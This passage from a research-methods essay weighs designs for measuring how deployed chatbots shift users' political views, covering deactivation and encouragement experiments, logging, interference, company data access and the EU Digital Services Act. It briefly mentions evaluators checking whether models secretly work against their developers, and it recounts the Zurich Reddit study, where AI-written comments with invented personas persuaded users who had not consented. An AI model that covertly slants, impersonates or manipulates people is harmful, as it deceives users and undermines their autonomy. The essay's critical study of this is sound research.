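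### Choosing something to compare a chatbot with

The Meta and X experiments had an obvious baseline in the chronological feed. A chatbot can't reply without its model, so researchers have to choose another baseline, and what the result means depends on that choice.

| Baseline | What the comparison estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot with memory off | Effect of adapting answers to past conversations | Misses any leaning that all users get |
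| Same chatbot without one added behavior | Effect of that behavior | Can't show whether the ordinary version shifts views |
| Another model | Difference between two products | Both may shift views |
| Web search | Effect of asking a chatbot rather than searching | Many search engines now show AI-written answers too |
| No chatbot | Effect of having a chatbot at all | Depends on what people do instead |

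Turning memory off is the closest match to a chronological feed, because it removes one kind of personalization and leaves people with the same product. But it is a weak treatment, since memory moved ChatGPT's answers only 0.10 SD towards the user's own party in the Princeton audit. A study that compared memory on with memory off would probably find no effect on opinions, and that result would not rule out ChatGPT shifting all its users' views in one direction.

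Another model is not a neutral baseline either. Among the seven models that Chen and colleagues told to persuade people, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If a study compared two models and found no difference, both might have shifted opinions by the same amount. Comparing models is useful, though, for measuring what happens when Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots.

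Web search is a better baseline for studying whether politics will change as people move from search engines to chatbots. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used this baseline to study shopping in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book with either a traditional search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five models. A political study could also use several models, so that its result depends less on the quirks of one product.

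When an experiment compares using a chatbot with not using one, the result also depends on what people do instead. For example, in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), Zhu and colleagues compared a chatbot with essay writing and cautioned that the writing task was not a trivial placebo. Participants rated its mental demands at 6.41 on a nine-point scale, against 7.02 for the chatbot. A small difference between the two groups could therefore mean that both activities changed people.

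### Starting before habits form

On X, switching on the algorithmic feed shifted some political views, but switching it off for people already used to it did not. If chatbots work the same way, a study of established users could miss most of the chatbots' effect. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may already have changed their mind about some issues or started reading a news site it recommended, and researchers would not undo either change by altering the chatbot now.

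The closest chatbot version would recruit people who don't use chatbots and give a random half of them access. This would estimate the effect of starting to use a chatbot, but only for people who don't already use one. About half of US adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. Chatbots had been free and widely advertised for more than three years by then, so non-users probably differ from users in age, trust in AI or interest in technology. Some of the control group would also start using a chatbot during the study.

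Giving chatbots to people who don't use them will get harder as the pool of non-users shrinks, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recommend also running experiments that withhold access from existing users. Their own experiment suggests that the effect of withholding access depends on how long a person has used a chatbot. When people stopped using AI for two weeks, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. This result may not carry over to political opinion, but researchers studying political views would be wise to recruit both new and long-standing users and estimate the effect in each group.

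Researchers can also run experiments on new features, because even long-standing users have not yet formed habits around them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used a chatbot by text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The outcomes included loneliness and emotional dependence on AI, but not political views. If each version had a third of the participants and earlier answers explained 70% of the variation in later ones, the experiment could have reliably detected differences in affective polarization of about 0.12 SD or more. The effects that now seem likely are smaller than that, but the same design with more people could test whether a new voice or memory feature changes users' political views.

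### Paying people to stop

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a random group of users to stay off a product and compare them with users who keep access. The difference estimates the effect of having the product, which also depends on what people do instead when they don't have it.

The two best-known political tests on Facebook gave different results. A randomized experiment with 2,897 people before the 2018 US midterms found that deactivation reduced issue polarization by a significant 0.10 SD and affective polarization by a nonsignificant 0.06 SD. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. They paid the control group $25 to deactivate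 for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of the remaining five.

Giving the control group a short break makes the groups more alike, but it also means that everyone in the study has agreed to quit for a while and goes through the same procedure. Dropout rates are therefore less likely to differ between the groups, and participants have a harder time guessing what the researchers expect of them.

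The table shows the 2020 results for people who stayed off the platform because of the payment. A negative number means deactivation reduced the outcome.

| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD, not significant | Near zero |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD, not significant | −0.030 SD, not significant |
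| Issue polarization | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded |
| Perceived legitimacy of the election | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded |
| Turnout | Effects above about 1.6 percentage points excluded | Effects above about 1.6 percentage points excluded |
| Net votes for Trump, from −1 to 1 | −0.026, not significant after adjustment | Not significant |

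Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, which partly follows automatically from leaving the platform where they post. The overall knowledge score combines knowledge of recent news, which fell among people without Facebook, and the ability to tell true stories from false ones, which may have improved slightly. The loss of news knowledge is fairly well established, since the French experiment in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found it too.

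Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for why issue polarization fell in 2018 but not in 2020. One is that political information was widely available during the presidential campaign, so losing access to Facebook may have mattered less. The other is that the two surveys covered different issues. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 2018 study was much smaller. The 2020 estimates deserve more weight, but they are mostly evidence about the weeks before a presidential election.

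Leaving Facebook led people to spend about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, which replaced roughly a quarter of the 43 minutes the control group spent on Facebook's mobile app. People who left also reported getting slightly less political information from other sources, including television.

### What ChatGPT users did without it

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the closest chatbot counterpart. It randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices.

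The researchers did not measure political outcomes. Compared with the control group, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely and reported more social support and more in-person contact. Their working time did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

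In a political version of the experiment, the sources people use in place of ChatGPT could affect the results. Someone without ChatGPT might ask a brother how to vote on a ballot measure, and relatives often share a person's politics. If the deactivated group became more partisan than the control group, the reason could be that ChatGPT moderates people's views or that their families make them more extreme. Researchers would need to ask people where they got their political information during the study.

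Adding political questions to this experiment would have revealed little. Five hundred people finished the main part, so even if earlier answers explained 70% of the variation in affective polarization, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or larger, more than four times the estimate for leaving Facebook. The treatment would also have removed very little political content. At the rate Zu found in North America, someone who has five chatbot conversations a day would bring up politics only once or twice in two weeks. By comparison, a typical US Facebook user in 2020 would have seen several hundred political posts in the five weeks that Allcott and colleagues studied.

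Uneven dropout is another concern. In the ChatGPT experiment, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, a gap of 12 points compared with only about two in the Facebook experiment. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results after adjusting for who left, but in a political study, a 12-point gap could easily produce a false effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation if people interested in politics were more likely to stay.

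Blocking chatbots may also become harder than blocking Facebook, as companies build AI into search engines, phones and office software. People who depend on ChatGPT for their jobs are unlikely to give it up for the $40 a week that the experiment paid. By the earlier calculation, each group would need 11,800 people to detect an effect of 0.02 SD on affective polarization. Paying one group that rate to stay off chatbots for six weeks would cost about $2.8 million in bonuses.

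### Encouraging people to use a chatbot

An encouragement design, like the one in Eke and colleagues' trial in Benin, takes nothing away from participants. The YouTube experiment in *How social media creators shape mass politics* also used this design. It was part of a larger study that encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months.

As in the earlier minimum-wage example, the intention-to-treat effect understates the effect on people whose behavior changes. Here, though, some people would use the product anyway. Suppose that 40% of people use a chatbot without encouragement and 70% use one with it. If encouragement never puts anyone off, the population contains three kinds of people:

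- 40% use the chatbot either way
- 30% don't use it either way
- 30% use it only if researchers encourage them

The people who would behave the same in either case contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. All of it comes from the 30% whose behavior changes, so

intention-to-treat effect = 0.30 × effect on people induced to use the chatbot.

If the groups differ by 0.02 SD, the effect on those people is

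0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 0.067 SD.

The division also increases the uncertainty. If the 95% interval around 0.02 ran from 0 to 0.04, the interval around 0.067 would run from 0 to about 0.13. Detecting an effect of 0.067 would take about 1,400 people per group if encouragement changed everyone's behavior, but about 15,700 if it changed the behavior of only 30%. Both sample sizes assume that earlier answers explain 60% of the variation in later ones.

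The formula is valid only if researchers assign the encouragement at random, it makes nobody use the chatbot less, and one person's encouragement doesn't affect another person's views. The encouragement must also change views only through use of the chatbot, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A weekly reminder to ask a chatbot about the election also reminds people of the election itself, so they may read more news, and the formula would count any resulting change in their views as an effect of the chatbot. This error is largest when few people respond to the encouragement. If use rose by only 3 percentage points, the same 0.02 SD would imply an effect of 0.67 SD, nearly twice that of an openly persuasive conversation in the stealth experiment. A more likely explanation would be that the encouragement itself had changed people's views.

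"Use" also needs a definition, because someone who tries a chatbot once and someone who consults it daily both count as users in the example. Allcott and colleagues instead measured how far each person's days on Facebook fell compared with the control group's average. The payments reduced use by about 83%, so their estimate of −0.031 SD for affective polarization corresponds to an intention-to-treat effect of about −0.026 SD. The two estimates are close because the payments changed behavior so much.

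An experiment that encourages people to use chatbots measures the effect only on those who respond to the encouragement. It can't measure the effect on the 40% who already use chatbots, who may matter more to an election because there are more of them.

The study of creators suggests an improvement. It assigned some participants to creators who mostly made political content and others to creators who mostly did not, and separately varied whether participants received a payment or only a recommendation. Comparing people assigned to the two kinds of creator keeps the encouragement constant. A chatbot study could encourage everyone to use the same chatbot, but suggest questions about public policy to half of them and questions about cooking or travel to the rest. The policy suggestions could still make people think more about politics, but the general effects of being paid and reminded would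 cancel out.

### Changing replies with outside software

Piccardi and colleagues reordered X feeds with a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide that draws on the same work, explains how other researchers can do this without a platform's help. Other teams have used extensions to remove content. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2023), an extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random group of participants. These experiments randomize one feature of the content and estimate that feature's effect on people who keep using the product.

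An extension could alter a chatbot's website in a similar way, but conversations are harder to edit than feeds. Hiding one post doesn't change the next, but if an extension rewrites a chatbot's reply, the company's servers still hold the original, and the chatbot's next reply may refer to something the user never saw. An extension could instead add hidden instructions to the user's message, though the chatbot might mention them. Most extensions also don't affect phone apps.

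A chat client built for the study avoids these problems. Participants type into the researchers' own website or app, which sends their messages to a commercial model along with instructions that participants don't see. In the stealth experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, the control group used such a client too, so an unfamiliar design or a missing feature would affect both groups equally.

A new client also lacks the memories in a person's usual account, and its model may behave differently from the one in the company's own product. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that participants who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk to a chatbot differently from ordinary users. On political questions, they might ask less or sound more reasonable.

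Even so, this is probably the best design for testing a specific behavior, because researchers control exactly what differs between the groups and participants still decide when to bring up politics.

### Recording what people saw

An extension that changes a feed can also count the posts people see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could therefore report that 6.6% of the content their participants saw was toxic, which shows readers how much there was to hide. A chatbot study similarly needs to record how many people raised a topic, how often they raised it, and what the chatbot told them.

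Self-reports are a poor substitute for account data. Two weeks after the ChatGPT deactivation experiment ended, the two-week deactivation group reported using AI less than the control group, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 participants who shared their account data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent on ChatGPT. The smaller sample may explain some of the discrepancy, but people may also have reported the change they thought they had made.

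Chat clients built for a study can log everything automatically. For chatbots people already use, researchers can ask users to donate their transcripts. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection from 300 users recruited through the survey site Prolific. The users requested their ChatGPT histories under the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to copies of their personal data, and uploaded the files to the researchers' website. The conversations are longer and cover more time than those in public collections, so researchers can follow how someone's use changes. The researchers excluded the profile file, but a chat history can still reveal a person's identity. People with something to hide are also less likely to donate.

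Language models can label conversations so that researchers don't have to read every one. In Zu's study, an initial screen removed messages with no plausible political content, and two language models labeled the rest. A field experiment could use the same method and keep only the labels, such as the topic, the date and which side the reply favored.

Logs can also greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. In a stealth design, both chatbots behave identically until a user first raises the policy, so the treatment can't affect who raises it. Researchers can therefore compare only the users in each group who raised it, leaving out the rest, who only add noise. In the previous section's example, where 10% of users have a relevant conversation that moves them by 0.36 SD, detecting the average effect on everyone took about 4,800 people per group. Detecting the effect among those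 who raised the policy takes about 48 of them per group, which means recruiting about 480 people per group. Multiplying that effect by 10% gives the average effect on everyone.

This method works only if the researchers apply the same rule to both groups and count only the first time each person mentions a topic, because what the chatbot said may affect how often people return to it. The method also fails for deactivation experiments, because nobody can know which questions people would have asked a chatbot they weren't using.

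### When one person's treatment affects others

Interference occurs when one participant's treatment changes another person's outcome. In most experiments, researchers assume there is none. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from a network of political scientists, an experiment that ignores interference can greatly over- or underestimate the effect of giving a program to everyone. *Testing product changes with network effects* (Karrer, Shi and Bhole, 2021) describes interference as a threat to the validity of Facebook's product tests.

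Suppose using a chatbot moves people's views by 2 points. People also move by 2 points if everyone they talk to uses it, or by 1 point if half of them do. Researchers give the chatbot to a random half of a town. Users move by 2 + 1 = 3 points and non-users by 1 point, so the experiment finds an effect of 2 points. If the whole town used the chatbot, everyone would move by 4 points. Spreading the participants across the country would remove the 1-point effect from both groups, so the experiment would still find 2 points.

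A message can have a larger effect through recipients' friends than on the recipients themselves. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports an experiment that randomized messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. The average direct effect was tiny, but the messages led about 60,000 more people to vote directly and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that ignored friends would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes. The indirect effect appeared only among close friends who interacted often on Facebook.

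Some effects reach treated and untreated people alike without passing from friend to friend, so comparing the two groups can't detect them. For example, newspapers might change what they publish if readers get their news from chatbots, and campaigns might write material for chatbots to find. Allcott and colleagues note the same limit on their results, since eliminating Facebook altogether could change what news outlets cover.

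Private chats reduce interference between participants but don't eliminate it. On a feed, changing how one person posts directly changes what other people see. A chatbot's reply reaches other people only if the user passes it on. If a few thousand participants are spread across the country, few of them will know each other, so the estimate of the direct effect should be nearly free of interference.

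People do pass things on, however. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and participants later wrote mock social media posts. Chatbots arguing against the theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while those arguing for it had little effect. Because the posts were an exercise, the experiment can't show how far a private conversation would spread, but it suggests that a study of individual users could miss benefits as well as harms.

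Researchers can capture some of these effects by assigning whole groups, such as towns or university dormitories. This increases the sample they need, because members of a group tend to have similar views. With groups of m people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Randomly assigning groups of 50 people, with a within-group correlation of 0.02 in the outcome, requires about twice as many people as assigning individuals (1 + 49 × 0.02 ≈ 2). Even assigning whole towns would miss changes in national news coverage.

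### A study that combines the strongest parts

A study could control the replies through a client built for the purpose, encourage participants to use chatbots more for politics, and use logs to identify who was exposed. It would recruit regular chatbot users from both parties, along with a separate group who had only recently started. *Experiments on Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues) discusses recruiting through targeted social media advertisements, which might help to find the newer users.

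Before the study, some participants would donate their chat histories so the researchers could choose six policy issues that people already ask about. All participants would answer questions on those issues, rate each party separately and rank policy priorities, then use the client for eight weeks. A random half would get an ordinary model. The other half would get the same model, instructed to favor one side of the six issues when they came up. The favored side would be the same for everyone. Using several issues avoids relying on a policy that hardly anyone mentions, and keeping the favored side fixed lets the researchers distinguish a shift in the same direction across participants from a change in the distance between parties.

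Half the people in each group, chosen at random, would also receive a weekly suggestion to ask their chatbot about the news. Because the suggestion is the same for both chatbots, its effect on political interest should largely cancel out when researchers measure the difference between the two groups. Comparing that difference among people with and without the suggestion would show whether the chatbot's average influence grows as people use it more for politics.

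If a quarter of participants raised at least one of the issues and their views on it moved by 0.10 SD, comparing the two chatbots would require about 2,500 participants per group, of whom about 630 would have raised an issue. Allowing for the 22% dropout rate in the X experiment raises this to about 3,200 per group, or 6,400 in total. Detecting the same effect as an average over all participants, including those who raised none of the issues, would take about four times as many. These figures assume that earlier answers explain 60% of the variation in later ones. Estimating the effect separately for each party, or for people with and without the weekly suggestion, would take more participants.

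After eight weeks, a random half of those with the slanted model would switch to the ordinary one for another eight weeks, while the rest kept the slanted one. This would test whether an effect lasts after its cause is removed, which the X experiment could not do. At the start of the second period, some of the control group would have one openly persuasive conversation as a benchmark. Everyone would answer the final survey at the end of that period. If the study took place before an election, the researchers could also check turnout against state voting records, as Allcott and colleagues did.

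Each participant could also invite a partner or close friend who isn't using the client to answer the same surveys. If the partners and friends of people with the slanted chatbot shifted their views in the same direction, the researchers would have a first estimate of how much the chatbot's political influence spreads beyond its users.

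## Who can run such experiments on deployed chatbots, and under what rules?

Only the company that runs a chatbot can randomly assign people to different versions of the product they already use and see all of their conversations. Outside researchers can experiment on a copy or study conversations that users hand over, but they need the company's cooperation to test the product itself. Meta cooperated with outside researchers in 2020, on terms that the project's own observer advised others not to copy. The outside assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to in late 2026 are working on other questions.

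### What only the company can do

A company can switch memory off for a random group of users, in the phone app and on the website, without asking anyone to install anything. It can include people who would never volunteer for a study. It also knows when it updates the model, while outsiders may have to guess from the chatbot's answers.

Companies can also reach enough people to detect small effects. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD on views about a single policy would take about 31,400 chatbot users, split into two groups. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But chat logs don't reliably show what people believe, so even a company with access to them has to survey users. If 1.3% of those invited took part, as on Facebook in 2020, the company would need to invite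 about 2.4 million people, or 1.5% of ChatGPT search's EU users.

Companies also usually face weaker consent rules. University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board, while US federal rules on human research generally don't cover a company's tests of its own product. If a company ran the eight-week stealth experiment on 10 million users and got the same 1-point shift, about 100,000 people would change their answer on the policy.

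The table compares the ways to study a deployed chatbot.

| Route | Can researchers randomize the real product? | Which conversations can they study? | What can the company control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration like Meta's | Yes | Company staff analyze the logs | Which data and product changes to allow |
| Data request under EU law | No | Possibly some from ChatGPT, from January 2027 | It can ask the regulator to amend a request |
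| Donated chat histories | No | Those of volunteers | What the exported file contains |
| Assessors inside the company | Not in the announced OpenAI pilots | Mainly records from training and testing | Access and redactions |
| Chatbot client built for a study | No, only a copy | All those held in the client | Whether the underlying model stays available |

### How Meta and the academics divided control

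Allcott and colleagues report that the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block any results. Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time, and it kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' data on their own computers. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys and matched participants to voting records, using names and addresses that the researchers could not see.

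Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years, including more than 500 hours of meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta could refuse anything that endangered users' privacy or broke a legal obligation, and that it did not let the academics invent new features to test. They could only test changes such as a chronological feed or deactivation. A chatbot company with the same rule might allow a test of memory but not of a new version designed to be less sycophantic.

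Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. Wagner notes a possible innocent explanation, which is that experiments are quicker to analyze and easier to publish in a leading journal. The academics agreed, but as a result the first headlines were mostly favorable to Meta.

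Meta and the academics kept their publicity separate. Meta wanted to release Nick Clegg's statement about the findings before the papers appeared, but held it back after the lead academics objected. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence.

### "Independence by permission"

In "Independence by permission" (*Science*, 2023), Wagner judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations. The academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. Wagner argued that truly independent researchers would need some funding from outside the company, access to the raw data, a way to learn from insiders how the platform works, and a say in which work comes first.

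Learning how the platform works may be the hardest of these to guarantee. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. In one case, the academics asked for data on who follows whom and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using network data of a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. The risk is at least as great with chatbots, because a company could update its model during an experiment, much as Meta changed Facebook's ranking in November 2020.

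The academics defended the arrangement mainly by saying that they took no money from Facebook, which Joshua Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) was "crucial to our independence." Meta also said, in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence. The stronger defense, which Wagner accepts, is that nobody could have run these experiments without Meta.

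Both sides are partly right, because the rules protected what the academics could report much better than what they could ask. Refusing payment also limits who can take part, since many researchers outside wealthy US universities could not afford to give years of work to such a project. Other researchers can now apply to use the project's data through ICPSR, a social science archive with its own access agreement, according to FPF (2023), a privacy think tank. They can then question the analysis, but they cannot run a different experiment.

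### Can European law open ChatGPT to researchers?

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, sets extra duties for the biggest services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", one of the categories with these duties. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated in this way, Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including harm to electoral processes, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

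Article 40 of the law gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request public or non-public data to study these risks or check whether a company's countermeasures work. They apply to the regulator in the country where the service is established, which for ChatGPT is Ireland. If the regulator approves, it asks the company for the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

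Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on a service's interface, and researchers don't need vetting to use it. The provision is much less useful for studying ChatGPT, where nearly all conversations are private, than for studying a social network, where many posts are public.

It is unclear whether either route applies to ordinary conversations. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web, but many of its replies involve no search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the law should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Conversations of the latter kind matter far more for research on persuasion.

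Vermeulen and Lemoine see a possible way around this. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, and they think there is a case that the chat function is one. The Commission says it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function counts. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the legal scholar Tobias Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how regulators apply it.

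Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, even read generously, would not replace cooperation like Meta's, because it lets researchers request data but not make a company run an experiment. They might be able to get results from tests OpenAI has already run for its own purposes. The law also concerns risks within the EU, so it would be little help in studying voters in Ohio.

Donated chat histories, like those in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoid the legal uncertainty, because people can share their own conversations whether or not the chatbot searched the web. Researchers can also ask donors for their opinions, which a company's logs would not include. But donors choose to take part, and a history shows only what the chatbot wrote, not what the person would have believed without reading it.

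### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI followed with pilots for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, their work covers alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems.

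The published plans do not mention political influence on users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details for three of the four evaluators. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's own AI research.

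Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest to the subject. It describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Manipulation could include slanted political answers, but Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, not measure whether users change their minds.

Wagner's phrase also describes these arrangements. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether to grant further access, can request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models used only inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration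 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Transluce's terms would improve on the Meta project's in one respect, because Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Under a similar rule in 2020, readers would have learned about the refused network data from the paper itself. Researchers experimenting on a deployed chatbot could adopt this rule and also publish a dated list of every change to the model.

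### An experiment on people who had not agreed

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided needing a company's permission by posting AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum of almost four million users where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of its preliminary results, reports that the researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

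The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the text of the post. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a language model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the winner in a knockout contest, and the system waited around 15 minutes before posting it.

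The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every comment for harmful content. But the people who received the comments did not know they were in an experiment or that a machine had written the arguments. The team planned to tell the forum only afterwards.

When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-written comments. Some accounts had also used invented personal histories, including that of a rape survivor. Reddit condemned the study and threatened legal action. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

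In the summary, which still circulates, personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human comments. But the comparison with humans was not randomized, since human commenters chose which posts to answer. The AI replies were also each selected as the best of 16 drafts. The researchers dropped more than half of the posts because those posts were later deleted, which could bias the results if the replies affected who deleted a post.

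The random comparison between personalized and generic replies is sounder, but too small to be useful. With about 160 posts in each group, the standard error of the difference is roughly 4 percentage points, so the 1-point gap is very weak evidence either way. The study also did not check whether people's new opinions lasted.

### Agreeing to a study without knowing its hypothesis

Participants in Meta's experiments did not know which group they were in either, but they had agreed to take part. They received between $5 and $20 for most surveys. According to Allcott and colleagues, they could also withdraw and have their data removed, as far as technically possible, until the project separated the data from their identities. Participants in the eight-week stealth experiment were told less, because the experiment depended on their not knowing that the chatbot would argue against them. Even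 so, they were using a chatbot built for research, whereas the Reddit users had gone to a forum to talk to other people.

Telling participants everything could change the behavior researchers want to measure. Someone who knows a chatbot may argue against their view on the minimum wage might ask about wages just to see what it does. They might also distrust its answers, or give the survey response they think the researchers want. The evidence on distrust is mixed. A warning helped people resist political persuasion by AI but made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, which dealt with conspiracy theories.

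These reactions can push the result in opposite directions. In the earlier example, 10% of users had a conversation that moved them by 0.36 SD, so the average effect was 0.036 SD. If full disclosure led 40% to bring up the policy but halved the effect on each of them to 0.18 SD, the average would be 0.40 × 0.18 = 0.072 SD. The measured effect would be twice the average effect on ordinary users.

A reasonable compromise is to tell people before they join that the chatbot's answers may differ between participants, including on political subjects, and that the researchers will explain how at the end. People who object can then decline, and those who join won't know which answers to watch for. Those who decline may differ from those who join, so the sample may be somewhat less typical.

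Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants what the study tested and which version they used, correct any false claims the chatbot made, and offer them another chance to withdraw their data. This debriefing can undo part of the effect, so researchers who want to know how long the effect lasts have to delay it until after the final survey.

That delay is hardest to justify during an election. If 3,200 people in a study used a slanted chatbot, a quarter of them raised an issue on the ballot, and support in that group shifted by 5 percentage points, about 40 votes would change. Spread across a country, those votes would almost certainly not affect the result, but about 40 people would have voted differently because of arguments researchers had planted. Researchers can avoid this by choosing issues that are not on the ballot, or by debriefing everyone before voting begins and giving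 up on measuring effects on the vote.
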